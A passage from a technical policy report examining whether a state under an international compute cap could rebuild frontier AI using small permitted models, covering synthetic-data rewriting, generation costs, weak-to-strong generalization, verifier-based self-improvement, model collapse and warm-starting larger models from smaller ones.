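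The largest student is the one that matters for a rebuild, but it was trained only briefly. It had 6.2 billion parameters and saw 21 billion tokens, or about 3 tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb for efficient training is about 20. The result shows that a small rewriter's data helps a larger student early in training, but not that the help lasts through a full run.

Variety mattered more than correctness when Niklaus and colleagues compared two rewriters of 1.7 billion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3 always produced a problem with a solution, while Hugging Face's SmolLM2 finished its solution only 68% of the time. Students trained on SmolLM2's data nevertheless performed better, probably because Qwen 3's output was too repetitive. In a larger sample of 10,000 texts from Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same word.

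Developers already rewrite text on the scale of a large model's training run. Trinity Large, which Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026) describe in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, has 400 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token. It trained on 17 trillion tokens drawn from a mix of 20 trillion. DatologyAI prepared the mix and generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages with methods that build on *BeyondWeb*. If all the synthetic text went into the mix, it made up two fifths of the total. The Russian company Yandex also pretrained its newest base model on a blend of natural, partly synthetic and fully synthetic text, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). In test runs of 2 trillion tokens, replacing Yandex's older mixture with the new one raised the average score from 63.0 to 67.0, a larger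 gain than its changes to the model's design and training settings produced combined. However, the comparison covers the whole mixture, so it doesn't show how much the synthetic part contributed.

### Text and exercises that a model invents

When a model has to supply the content of the training data itself, developers have usually chosen a strong one. Microsoft used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write much of the training text for phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. Epoch AI estimates that generating this text took about 25% as much compute as pretraining phi-4, which it considers a relatively extreme case.

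Having a model invent text has not clearly been worth the extra expense over having it summarize existing text. *BeyondWeb* includes a test of Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral 8x7B wrote about given topics. A 1-billion-parameter student trained partly on Cosmopedia scored 47.1%, while a student trained on web page summaries written by a smaller 8-billion-parameter model scored 46.7%. When DatologyAI had the same 8-billion-parameter model invent continuations for half-finished paragraphs, the student scored 46.2%, the same as it would have with an equal amount of real text.

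The purest test so far is SYNTH, the data set behind *It's All Training*. It contains about 80 billion tokens in eight languages, all of them synthetic. Two models wrote most of it. One, a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model that PleIAs had adapted to the task, wrote questions about passages from 58,698 Wikipedia articles, and the other wrote answers with the reasoning behind them. Because each answer is based on a passage, SYNTH lies between reorganising existing text and inventing new text. Both models learned their tasks from examples written by a frontier model, so a state that had deleted its frontier models would need saved examples, or a weaker model to write new ones, to repeat the method.

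PleIAs trained students of 56 million to 594 million parameters on SYNTH, plus one that has 13.2 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. All of them did less computation per token than the model that wrote the questions. The 594-million-parameter student saw 158 billion tokens, counting repeats. It came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 points on open-ended ones, although Qwen3-0.6B trained on roughly 36 trillion tokens. PleIAs also trained two identical models, one on Wikipedia and one on educational documents, and gave them some post-training so that they could answer test questions at all. Both trailed the SYNTH model, by 11 to 17 points.

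Niklaus and colleagues got a much worse result from SYNTH. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 21 billion tokens of an earlier release, and it scored 10.0, against 13.8 for DCLM, a well-filtered collection of web text. The two tests used different web text for comparison and different ways of questioning the models. SYNTH teaches a model to reason and answer like an assistant, but Niklaus and colleagues tested how well it predicted the next words of a text, which might explain part of the gap. Because SYNTH's results vary so much with the test, they are weak evidence that synthetic text alone could pretrain a frontier model.

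Models trained on SYNTH also have little factual knowledge beyond its seed articles. PleIAs asked the largest one about people, places and things. On subjects from the seed articles, it declined to answer 20% of the time, and 82% of the checkable claims in its answers were right. On 600 other Wikipedia subjects, it declined 67% of the time, and 62% of its checkable claims were right. A web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token declined only 7% of the time on those 600 subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were right.

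Producing exercises is a more promising use of a small model, because a program can often compute the answers. For arithmetic, PleIAs took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers at random and had software recalculate each solution, while an 8-billion-parameter model wrote the steps. This check catches mistakes the model would miss in its own work.

Practice tasks take more work to build, since each needs a situation, tools and a way to score the result. According to Epoch AI, Moonshot AI used models to build practice environments for its Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading criteria. PleIAs tried a simpler version, using two 12-billion-parameter models to write 532,000 examples in which an assistant picks the right tool from an invented menu. The 594-million-parameter student had never called a tool before it trained on these examples, and afterwards it scored 53.1%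 on a standard test of tool use. It learned by copying the examples, without reinforcement learning. PleIAs says that its exercises suit small models, and that larger ones would need new material such as code and long, multi-step tasks.

### How much the web text does by itself

If the facts in rewritten text come from the web, the web text may account for most of the training benefit. A state rebuilding frontier AI would have that text anyway, so its permitted models would add little.

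In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, student models did better when trained on a mix of synthetic and original text than on synthetic text alone, whichever of four formats the rewriter used. With pages rewritten as tutorials, students trained on the mix scored 14.3, and those trained only on synthetic text scored 12.3. The students trained only on synthetic text did worse mainly on everyday language and common sense, which tidy question-and-answer text teaches poorly. The best share of synthetic text was between 60% and 80%.

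But training on more web text did not match adding rewritten text. Maini and colleagues compared models of about 1.3 billion parameters on eight general tests. The model trained on 85 billion tokens of web text plus rewritten versions of it averaged 49.4%. Models trained on original text alone averaged 47.3% with 170 billion tokens, 47.5% with 320 billion from another collection, and 47.4% with a trillion. In *BeyondWeb*, a model trained on 20 billion tokens of fresh web text scored 46.2%, while one trained on half as much web text plus an 8-billion-parameter model's rewriting of it scored 49.2%.

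Rewriting uses compute that could instead go to a longer training run. Yu and Xiong allowed for this in an earlier paper, *RePro* (2025). Their rewriter and student both had about 1 billion parameters, and the rewriter improved poor text from a pool of 72 billion tokens. For comparison, they trained a second student on the best 28.8 billion tokens in the pool, for long enough to match the combined compute of rewriting and training. The student with the rewritten text still did better in all five categories of test.

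Rewriting is also useful where good text is scarce. According to *From Data to Device* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model rewrote 84 billion tokens of mediocre German web text as 73 billion tokens of textbook and blog prose. A 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only on the result did as well as models trained on German text that was better to begin with. That student was smaller than its rewriter, but the largest student in Yu and Xiong's 2026 experiments was about twice the size of its rewriter. They gave models of 400 million, 1.1 billion and 2 billion parameters a tenth of the text that efficient training calls for, and had models of about 1 billion parameters rewrite it. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the originals. The two larger students beat models trained on fresh text throughout.

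Some of these gains may come from the rewritten data resembling the tests, since rewriters often turn pages into questions and answers, and most benchmarks consist of questions. Niklaus and colleagues make this point themselves. Their students improved most on reading comprehension and factual knowledge but fell behind on two tests of common sense.

The saving depends on what data the rebuilder would otherwise have used. DatologyAI's largest figure is that a student of 8 billion parameters needed 7.7 times fewer tokens to reach a given score than with nearly unfiltered web text. Compared with Nvidia's synthetic data, the factor was 2.7. Frontier developers already use rewritten text, and *BeyondWeb* lists Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose makers report using it or gaining from it. Subtracting this saving from the FLOP of a recent frontier run would therefore count it twice. A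 rebuilding state with permitted models could keep the benefit. Without them, it would have to train on poorer text for several times as long or rely on whatever synthetic text it had saved.

### What ten trillion tokens would cost

To produce a token, a model performs about one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model that wrote 10 trillion tokens, a good part of a large model's pretraining data, would therefore need:

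2 × (7 × 10^9 parameters) × (10^13 tokens) = 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP

This is 14% of the 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow for a single training run, and about 0.14% of a 10^26 FLOP run.

This estimate assumes that the model uses all its parameters for each token and that the extra computation for long texts is negligible. It counts only the tokens the model writes, but a model that rewrites existing text must also read its sources, which would double the total if they were as long as the results. Any text that developers discarded would add to the total in proportion. Even at 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the work would use just over a quarter of the cap.

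The generator's size changes the result more than any of these corrections. A rewriter with 1 billion parameters, which was enough in most of Niklaus and colleagues' tests, would need 2 × 10^22 FLOP. One with 70 billion would need 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed the cap on a training run if the cap counted generation. The EU's AI Act counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, but President Biden's executive order on AI did not.

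Chips generate text less efficiently than the FLOP count suggests, so measured speeds give a better estimate of how long it takes. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to generate FinePhrase, a public data set of 486 billion tokens, in about six days on 100 Nvidia H100 chips, or 14,700 chip-hours. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take about 300,000 chip-hours. A 7-billion-parameter model is four times as large as SmolLM2, so if its speed fell in proportion, it would need about 1.2 million chip-hours, or about seven weeks on 1,000 chips and five days on 10,000.

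### Data made while the cap is in force

A limit on training does not restrict inference, so a state could stockpile training data over the years the limit is in force. The AI Futures Project warned of this pitfall.

Generating the data before breaking the agreement would save a state little time. With 10,000 chips, it could generate its 10 trillion tokens within a week of breaking the agreement, while a 10^26 FLOP training run would take about 290 days on the same chips. A stockpile would save more time for a state that started with few chips and was waiting for more, although it could generate data on those few chips during the wait.

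Finding out which data works takes longer. Niklaus and colleagues generated more than a trillion tokens to compare instructions, rewriters and sources, and trained a new student for each comparison. Training a student of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens takes about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a six-thousandth of the proposed cap. This kind of research could therefore continue throughout a restraint that limited only the size of training runs. A state could then begin a rebuild with its data already generated and tested on small students. The main uncertainty would be whether the results held for a student a hundred times larger.

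The synthetic datasets FinePhrase and SYNTH are already free to download, and Nvidia has published about 1.5 trillion tokens of rewritten text. An agreement that banned generating new training data would not remove this existing data.

A stock also has limits that more chips would not overcome. It draws on a finite amount of human text, and a model that keeps rewriting the same pages, or trains on its own output, may produce less and less varied text. In DatologyAI's longer runs, students trained on rewrites in a single style, such as questions and answers, gained early and then levelled off, while those trained on many styles kept improving.

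A stock of text generated in advance also cannot adapt to a student that does not exist yet. Yu and Xiong's 2026 method pauses when a student stops improving, trains the rewriter to produce text the student has not yet learned, and then continues. For their 400-million-parameter student, this text was worth 5.2 times as many tokens as repetition and 3 times as many as text from *RePro*, whose rewriter stays the same throughout. *RePro*'s text was therefore worth only about 1.7 times as much as repetition. The newer method also uses a wider range of formats, so adaptation cannot explain the whole difference, but a rebuilder who wanted the gain from adaptation would have to generate the text during the run.

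## When a student can exceed its teacher

A state that rebuilt frontier AI from permitted models would need its new model to surpass every model that helped to train it. A short argument concludes that this is impossible:

1. A teacher's outputs contain no information about the world that the teacher itself lacks.
2. The student learns only from those outputs.
3. A student that has no more information than its teacher cannot be more capable.

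The claim about the teacher's outputs follows from a theorem. But students usually learn from other sources too, and a model can become more capable without gaining any information. The argument therefore does not show that small models cannot bootstrap large ones, or that allowing small models under a cap is fairly safe.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem is the data-processing inequality. It concerns mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Let X stand for whatever in the world a task depends on, T for the teacher, D for the text it writes and S for the student. The information that D and S together give about X is the same whichever of them comes first:

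I(X; D) + I(X; S | D) = I(X; S) + I(X; D | S)

The bar means "given". I(X; S | D) is the information about the world that the student adds for somebody who already has the teacher's text, and it is zero if the student learned only from that text. The last term cannot be negative, so I(X; S) is at most I(X; D). By the same reasoning, I(X; D) is at most I(X; T).

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) applies this to a model trained repeatedly on its own output. At best, each version keeps the information the previous one had. In practice it loses some, because the sample is finite and the training imperfect. Random sampling makes the text more varied but adds no information about the world.

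The limit changes when something outside the model influences which outputs it trains on. If V is this outside signal, then:

I(X; next model) ≤ I(X; current model) + I(X; V | current model)

The last term is the information in the signal that the model doesn't already have. A proof checker, a program's tests or a fixed teacher can supply it. The formula gives the most a model could gain, and actual training may achieve much less.

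Mutual information also doesn't account for how hard it is to work something out. A model that has learned the rules of Python has, in this sense, all the information it needs to predict what any Python program will print. It still gets many of these predictions wrong, and could improve a great deal just by applying the rules better.

Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, tested whether a model can improve with no outside signal. They had a 500-million-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family write about 5 million tokens without any prompt, then trained it on that text without checking whether it was correct. The model improved on reasoning, mathematics and programming tests, while training on the same amount of ordinary text brought no such gains. Some of the improvement, including the largest gain in school arithmetic, faded as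 training continued.

The same procedure didn't improve a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta in mathematics and made it worse at programming. The small Qwen model also improved less when trained on text from a stronger model in a newer Qwen family than when trained on its own text. Alemohammad and colleagues think the training brings out abilities that pretraining had already put there. If so, a rebuilding state could gain a little this way but would not get anything that pretraining had left out.

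### Averaging out random mistakes

Suppose a teacher sorts photographs into dogs and wolves and is right 60% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random. Across 15 photographs of very similar dogs, the majority label is right about 79% of the time. Across 101 photographs, the figure is about 98%. A student trained on all the labels approximates this majority vote, because the pattern that most labels share is easier to learn than a long list of exceptions. This is consistent with the theorem, because the labels together contain more information than any one of them. The vote does not correct systematic mistakes, so if the teacher calls every husky a wolf, the student will learn to do the same.

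Xie, Luong and colleagues (2019), in *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification*, used this effect at Google to make a student surpass its teacher. They started with a 66-million-parameter network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Networks of this type labelled 85.0% of the test images correctly. This teacher labelled about 300 million other photographs, and the researchers kept those it was fairly confident about. They then trained a student with 480 million parameters on both collections, distorting its images and switching off random parts of the network so that it would not merely copy the teacher, which had labelled clean images.

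The student reached 87.6%. It then taught a second student of the same size, which reached 88.1%, and a third round reached 88.4%, up from the first teacher's 85.0%. A network as large as the students scored 85.5% when trained on the labelled photographs alone, so size explains only 0.5 of the 3.4 points gained. The noise was also important. In a smaller experiment, ordinary training gave 84.0%, while the method gave 85.1% with the noise and 84.3% without it.

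Besides their teachers' labels, these students trained on the original human labels in every round and on millions of real photographs that the first teacher had never trained on. For a language model, the equivalent is human text, which a rebuilding state would still have.

### A student with its own pretraining

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave the student no correct labels at all. The researchers, at OpenAI, wanted to know how people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels and had it label new examples. A larger model then trained on those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels, which gave the best score they could expect from it, the ceiling. They measured how much of the gap the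 student closed:

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

If the teacher scored 60%, the ceiling was 90% and the student scored 75%, the student would have recovered half of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

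| Task | Share recovered by simply training on the weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A term in the loss that rewards the student for confident predictions of its own raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
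| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest teachers, over 40% when teacher and student were close in size | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people would prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Extra training on the task's text, without labels |

Students beat their teachers in almost every case. Burns and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, which had already taught the students most of what the task required, so they only needed the weak labels to learn which task to do. Larger students also copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But when students were much larger than their teachers, they often improved at first and then got worse, because they began to learn the mistakes. With unlimited labels, a student would imitate its teacher perfectly and do no better.

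Later theory is mostly consistent with this. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) traces the main limits to the quality of the weak model and to the training objective, and warns against training the strong model for too long. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) attributes the gain to the student correcting some of the wrong labels and handling kinds of examples the teacher does not cover.

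For a rebuild, weak-to-strong generalization would help with post-training. A small permitted model could label examples for a much larger one without limiting the larger model to the small one's level. But OpenAI had already pretrained the large models in these experiments at full cost. A rebuilding state would have to do the same, because the method does not make pretraining cheaper.

### Many attempts and a check

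A verifier lets a teacher that is usually wrong produce training data that is always right. Suppose a teacher solves a certain problem 20% of the time. The state samples 16 attempts and keeps only those that pass a perfect verifier. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one correct solution is:

1 − 0.8^16 = 0.972, or about 97%

If a teacher solves a problem 20% of the time, 16 attempts produce 3.2 correct solutions on average and have a 97% chance of producing at least one. A student trained only on the correct solutions can end up solving such problems far more than 20% of the time. It can then become the teacher in the next round and reach harder problems. But the number of attempts needed rises quickly with difficulty. For the same 97% chance, the state would need about 355 attempts at a problem the teacher solves 1% of the time, and about 3,570 at one it solves 0.1%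 of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, because they come from the same weights and share the same gaps and misconceptions. A teacher that averages 20% may solve a fifth of the problems every time and the rest never, in which case 16 attempts solve no more problems than one. If it instead solves half the problems 40% of the time and the other half never, 16 attempts solve about 50% of all the problems.

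Verifiers also make mistakes, particularly those that check only the final answer. Checking final answers works when they are hard to guess, but someone who guesses 16 times at a multiple-choice question with four options will be right at least once 99% of the time, and the reasoning attached to the right answer will be worthless.

*rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a search to find solutions that a model rarely produces by itself. The main model in these Microsoft Research Asia experiments was based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and has 7 billion parameters. It wrote each solution one step at a time, with Python code for every step, and the search discarded any step whose code failed to run. Steps that often led to the correct final answer got higher scores, and the search spent more of its attempts on them. Programs that play Go also use this method, called Monte Carlo tree search.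 A second 7-billion-parameter model learned from the results to recognise promising steps.

The researchers ran this on 747,000 mathematics problems, trained the model on the best solutions it found, and repeated the process for four rounds. The table gives percentages of problems solved in a single attempt, except in the last row. OlympiadBench is a collection of olympiad-level problems.

| Model | MATH | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
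|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, 236 billion parameters (source of the first solutions) | 75.3 | 13.3 | 37.6 |
| 7-billion model before training | 58.8 | 0.0 | 21.8 |
| After round 1 | 69.6 | 3.3 | 34.7 |
| After round 2 | 73.6 | 10.0 | 39.0 |
| After round 3 | 75.8 | 16.7 | 44.1 |
| After round 4 | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.1 |
| After round 4, searching over 8 or 16 solutions | 89.4 | 50.0 | 65.3 |

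The small model started from a much larger model's solutions. By the third round it had passed the larger model on three tests, but after the fourth it was still behind on two others, one of school arithmetic and one of contest problems.

It had considerable outside help. The 236-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions for the first round. Every problem came with a final answer. Most of the problems were from public collections, and GPT-4 wrote some of the additional competition problems. But the search also contributed a lot. Guan and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of solutions. It scored 78.4 on MATH with the step-by-step search results, 72.4 with correct solutions sampled at random from its own third-round version, and 69.6 with the better of two public collections of GPT-4's solutions.

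The rounds also show that a model's chance of success varies from problem to problem. In the third round, the model had up to 32 searches per problem and solved 62% of the olympiad-level problems in the training set. If every search had the same independent chance of success on every problem, that chance would be about 3%, and 128 searches would solve about 98%. In the fourth round, Guan and colleagues used up to 128 extra searches with a better model and solved 81%. Some of the shortfall came from errors in the answer key, as 19 of the 20 unsolved problems they examined had the wrong answer on file.

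A stronger teacher still helped more than four rounds of this. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter R1 student, which also started from a mathematical Qwen2.5 model, scored 92.8 on MATH and 55.5 on AIME 2024. Guan and colleagues' model had to search over 64 solutions to each problem to come close, at 90.0 and 53.3. A state without a better teacher could therefore make progress in mathematics, but more slowly and with more computation per answer.

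Producing the data takes little compute. If each solution took 1,000 tokens, 16 solutions to each of 747,000 problems would come to 12 billion tokens, or about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP for a 7-billion-parameter model. Even if discarded steps multiplied this a hundredfold, the total would be under 2% of Scher and colleagues' cap.

### Problems that a model sets itself

A state with good verifiers might not even need a collection of problems. In Zhao, Wu and colleagues' *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model invents programming exercises and then solves them. In each exercise, the model must find the output of a program for a given input, an input that would make a program produce a given output, or a program that fits examples of inputs and outputs. Python then runs the code to check the answer.

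The model earns one reward for solving exercises and another for setting exercises of the right difficulty. The second reward is one minus the share of the model's attempts that succeed, or zero if none do. For example, the model earns 0.75 for setting an exercise that it solves in 2 of 8 attempts.

Zhao and colleagues began with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model specialised in programming. Training raised its average over three programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6 and its average over six mathematics tests from 23.9 to 39.1, although the training included no mathematics problems. Its overall average was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Models trained on human-written mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, with averages of up to 45.8.

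Much of the gain may again have come from drawing out abilities the model had already acquired in pretraining. Zhao and colleagues' method brought the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to an overall average of 46.8, while Alibaba's own instruction-following version, which went through conventional post-training, scores 46.7. The gains also varied with the starting model. Programming models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2.

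The increase with size helps a rebuilder, who could run the same loop on a much larger student. A Python interpreter or proof checker works equally well for a model of any size, so the rebuilder would not need to replace the verifier as the student improved. Such checks also do not limit a model to the level of human work. Li and colleagues point to Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, which reached the silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and to AlphaEvolve and similar systems, which have found algorithms better than the best human-designed ones.

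### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) is the best-known warning about training on synthetic data. It defines model collapse as a process in which, over successive generations, each model's output contaminates the next model's training data until the models no longer reflect the original data.

When each model is trained only on the previous model's output, rare things disappear first. Suppose one document in a million covers a certain subject, and a perfect model of that collection writes a million new documents. There is about a 37% chance that none of them covers the subject, in which case no later model encounters it. Imperfect training also adds errors, which accumulate from one generation to the next.

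Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated this with a pretrained 125-million-parameter model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement for the whole data set, trained the next version on the replacement, and continued for nine generations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each point, so lower is better. Training on the real text lowered it from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained only on generated text, lost between 20 and 28 points of that improvement. The loss was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

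Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) that the collapse comes from discarding the real data. If developers instead add each generation's output to the original data, the models stay stable. Shumailov and colleagues' own experiment with 10% of the original text is consistent with this. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theoretical work on language models, reaches the same conclusion about adding to real data versus replacing it. It also finds that synthetic data can help when real data is scarce and may do harm when real data is plentiful.

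A state rebuilding frontier AI could therefore avoid model collapse. It could mix synthetic text with human text it had kept from before the cap, which is also what worked best in the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues. It would need only one or two generations of models, not nine. The greater danger is that the permitted models would write a growing share of new web pages during a long cap. A state that relied on new web text and had no older archive might find that much of its supposedly real data was synthetic.

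### Facts and judgement

The successes above are nearly all in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer in seconds. Facts are different, because a model that has never seen the date of a battle can guess it 16 times without anything in its output showing which guess is right. It has to learn the date from a document, which then acts as its teacher.

A small model can help a larger one learn from documents. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes experiments in which synthetic data efficiently taught a model the facts in a particular collection of texts. But the model's perplexity on general pretraining text did not change, so it had learned those facts without becoming more capable overall. The paper also reports that a few examples are enough to bring out strong reasoning in a pretrained model, and concludes that pretraining is the bottleneck. It proposes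 having a model write synthetic text to improve its own pretraining, with no stronger teacher.

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) takes a more cautious view of rewriting, describing it as a way to get more from existing text, not as self-improvement. It reports that stronger students benefit more from synthetic data, which would favour a rebuilder with a large student. But the paper's own models, pretrained from scratch on only 200 million tokens, could not serve as the generator, so the researchers had to use a larger model. No experiment here shows a small model adding broad knowledge to a much larger one that already has the documents.

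The evidence is weakest for open-ended judgement, such as whether an essay is persuasive or which of two answers is more helpful. Weak-to-strong generalization did worst here, recovering about 10% of the gap. Using a model as the judge can also go wrong over time. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained a judge on its own verdicts. The judge had to infer what a user wanted and then decide whether a reply met those wishes. When tested on the same replies each round, it accepted fewer every time, until it rejected nearly all of them. Each round's criticisms looked reasonable, so the drift would have been hard to notice from within the training loop.

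Keeping the judge fixed prevents the drift, but the student then learns to satisfy that judge even where the judge is wrong. A state could use people as judges, as developers do now, though they are slow and expensive and may not recognise an answer better than their own. Some open-ended work eventually produces a result that could serve as a check, such as whether a research plan succeeds. But that result may take months, however many chips the state has, whereas a model can attempt thousands of programming exercises in an hour.

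## Warm-starting a large model from a small one

Verifiers and synthetic data add little broad knowledge, so a state rebuilding frontier AI would still have to pretrain its new model. Warm-starting might reduce the compute this takes. A model trained from random weights first has to learn grammar and common facts, which a permitted small model has already learned. If developers could put the small model's weights into the larger one, they could skip some of that early training. But those weights fill only a fraction of the larger model, so developers need a rule for filling the rest.

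### Enlarging a network without changing its output

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, showed how to enlarge a network so that it computes exactly what it did before. Networks consist of layers of units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Take a small network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two units and one output, y:

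h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 6h₂

If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 1, the units give 4 and 3, and the output is 4 + 18 = 22. To widen the layer, developers copy the second unit, including its incoming weights, and split its outgoing weight of 6 between the original and the copy:

h₃ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + 3h₂ + 3h₃

The output is now 4 + 9 + 9 = 22. It stays the same for every other input too, because the two halves always add up to the old contribution. The network has nine weights instead of six, so further training can adjust more of them. But training would change two identical units in the same way, so they would remain copies. Chen and colleagues therefore add a little random noise to the copy, unless the training method already treats the units differently.

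To deepen a network, developers insert a layer that passes its input through unchanged. In the example, the new layer would receive 4 and 3 and output 4 and 3. Training can then change its weights. This method works for units like these, but some other kinds cannot reproduce their input.

Chen and colleagues tested widening on an image-recognition network. They trained a version with about 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, then widened it to the standard size and continued training. The widened network reached the same final accuracy as a network trained from scratch, and did so sooner.

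### Stacked layers, learned mappings and copied experts

Warm-starting can work without preserving the small model's function. In stacking, developers copy all of a small model's layers and stack the copies, so that four copies of a 6-layer model make a 24-layer one. The larger model does not compute the same function, since the second copy works on the output of the first. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) compares four ways of growing a language model from 400 million to 1.1 billion parameters. Stacking gave the best results, ahead of methods that preserve the function.

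Wang, Panda and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training*, used a short training run to decide how to combine the old weights. In their method, LiGO, each weight of the large model is a weighted sum of weights from the small one. Giving every pair of old and new weights its own coefficient is impractical. For a simplified network with one square weight matrix per layer, growing from 6 layers of width 512 to 12 layers of width 768 would take about 11 trillion coefficients. LiGO uses a more compact formula:

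new layer l = Σⱼ w(l, j) × Bⱼ Wⱼ Aⱼᵀ

Wⱼ is the weight matrix of old layer j. Multiplying it by the matrices Aⱼ and Bⱼ expands it to the new width, and w(l, j) sets how much of the result goes into new layer l. In the simplified network, the formula has about 4.7 million coefficients. Wang and colleagues found that 100 training steps were enough to learn them. Stacking and Net2Net's widening are special cases of the formula.

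Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts. In each layer, they replace one block of the network with several parallel versions, called experts, and a small router picks one or a few for each token. This is why DeepSeek-R1 uses only a small part of its parameters at a time. Developers can turn an ordinary, or "dense", model into a mixture of experts by copying the block in each layer to make the experts and adding a new router, a method known as upcycling. The experts are identical at first, so the router's choice makes no difference, but they diverge as training continues.

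Suppose the copied block holds two thirds of a dense model's parameters, which is common, and the new model has eight experts and uses two per token. Copying alone then multiplies the parameter count by 5.7 and the FLOP per token by 1.7. The model is no more capable than before until it trains further, so its parameter count is a poor measure of its capability.

### Measured savings

The table shows the compute saved by growing a small model into a large one, in experiments that also trained the large model from scratch. All of them used dense language models.

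| Large model | Parameters | Size of the small model, relative to the large one | FLOP saved | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 110 million | about a third | 44.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| BERT-Large | 335 million | about a third | 45.2% | Wang and colleagues |
| BERT-Large | 335 million | about a tenth | 30.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT2-Medium | 345 million | about a third | 22.5% | Wang and colleagues |
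| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | about a quarter | 39%, early in training | Wang and colleagues |
| Llama-like | 1.1 billion | about a quarter | 33% | *Stacking Your Transformers* |
| Llama-like | 3 billion | about a quarter | 35% | *Stacking Your Transformers* |
| Llama-like | 7 billion | about a quarter | 35% | *Stacking Your Transformers* |

The small models behind the 44.7% and 22.5% figures have half the depth of the large ones and are also narrower, so they have about a third of the parameters. Wang and colleagues call them half as big, which is true only of their depth. The savings in the last three rows are net of training the small model. Those from Wang and colleagues are net of learning the mapping but apparently not of training the small model, and leaving that out is right for a state that already has one.

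Growth did not make the models worse. The grown BERT-Base averaged 82.6% on a standard set of language tests, compared with 82.3% for the one trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues also tried distilling the small model into the large one during pretraining, without reusing the small model's weights. That took 5.7% more FLOP than training from scratch, because running the teacher took more computation than its guidance saved. A rebuilder whose only teacher is smaller than the student may therefore gain more from the teacher's weights than from its output probabilities.

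Pistillo and Villalobos collected results from six papers, including Wang and colleagues', and put the saving between 20% and 76%. The 76% figure comes from an image classifier. The same method saved 39.2% on BERT-Base and 59.9% on a small GPT model, so the range for language models is closer to 20% to 60%. Regulators could use the full range as a margin of safety, but it is a poor guide to how much a rebuild would save.

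### How a 1% seed could save a third

A chart in Pistillo and Villalobos's paper seems to offer a rebuilder far more. It shows grown models matching ordinary ones with about 50% less compute. According to its caption, training the small model took only 1% of the total. The caption's footnote refers back to the list of six papers but doesn't make clear which one supplied the data.

The most relevant experiment is the 7-billion-parameter one in *Stacking Your Transformers*, a paper that Pistillo and Villalobos cite. The researchers trained a small model, or seed, with a quarter of the layers on 10 billion tokens. Each token took about a quarter as much compute as it would in the large model, so the seed used as much compute as training the large model on 2.5 billion tokens. They then stacked four copies of the seed and continued training. After using compute equivalent to 194 billion tokens,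 including the seed's, the grown model reached the loss that an ordinary model reached after 300 billion. The seed accounted for 1.3% of the grown model's compute.

The paper calls this a 54.6% speed-up, since 300 / 194 = 1.546, but compute fell from 300 to 194, a 35% reduction. Mistaking the speed-up for a reduction in compute would explain how a cut of about a third came to be reported as a half. If this is the experiment behind the chart, the seed cut compute by about a third.

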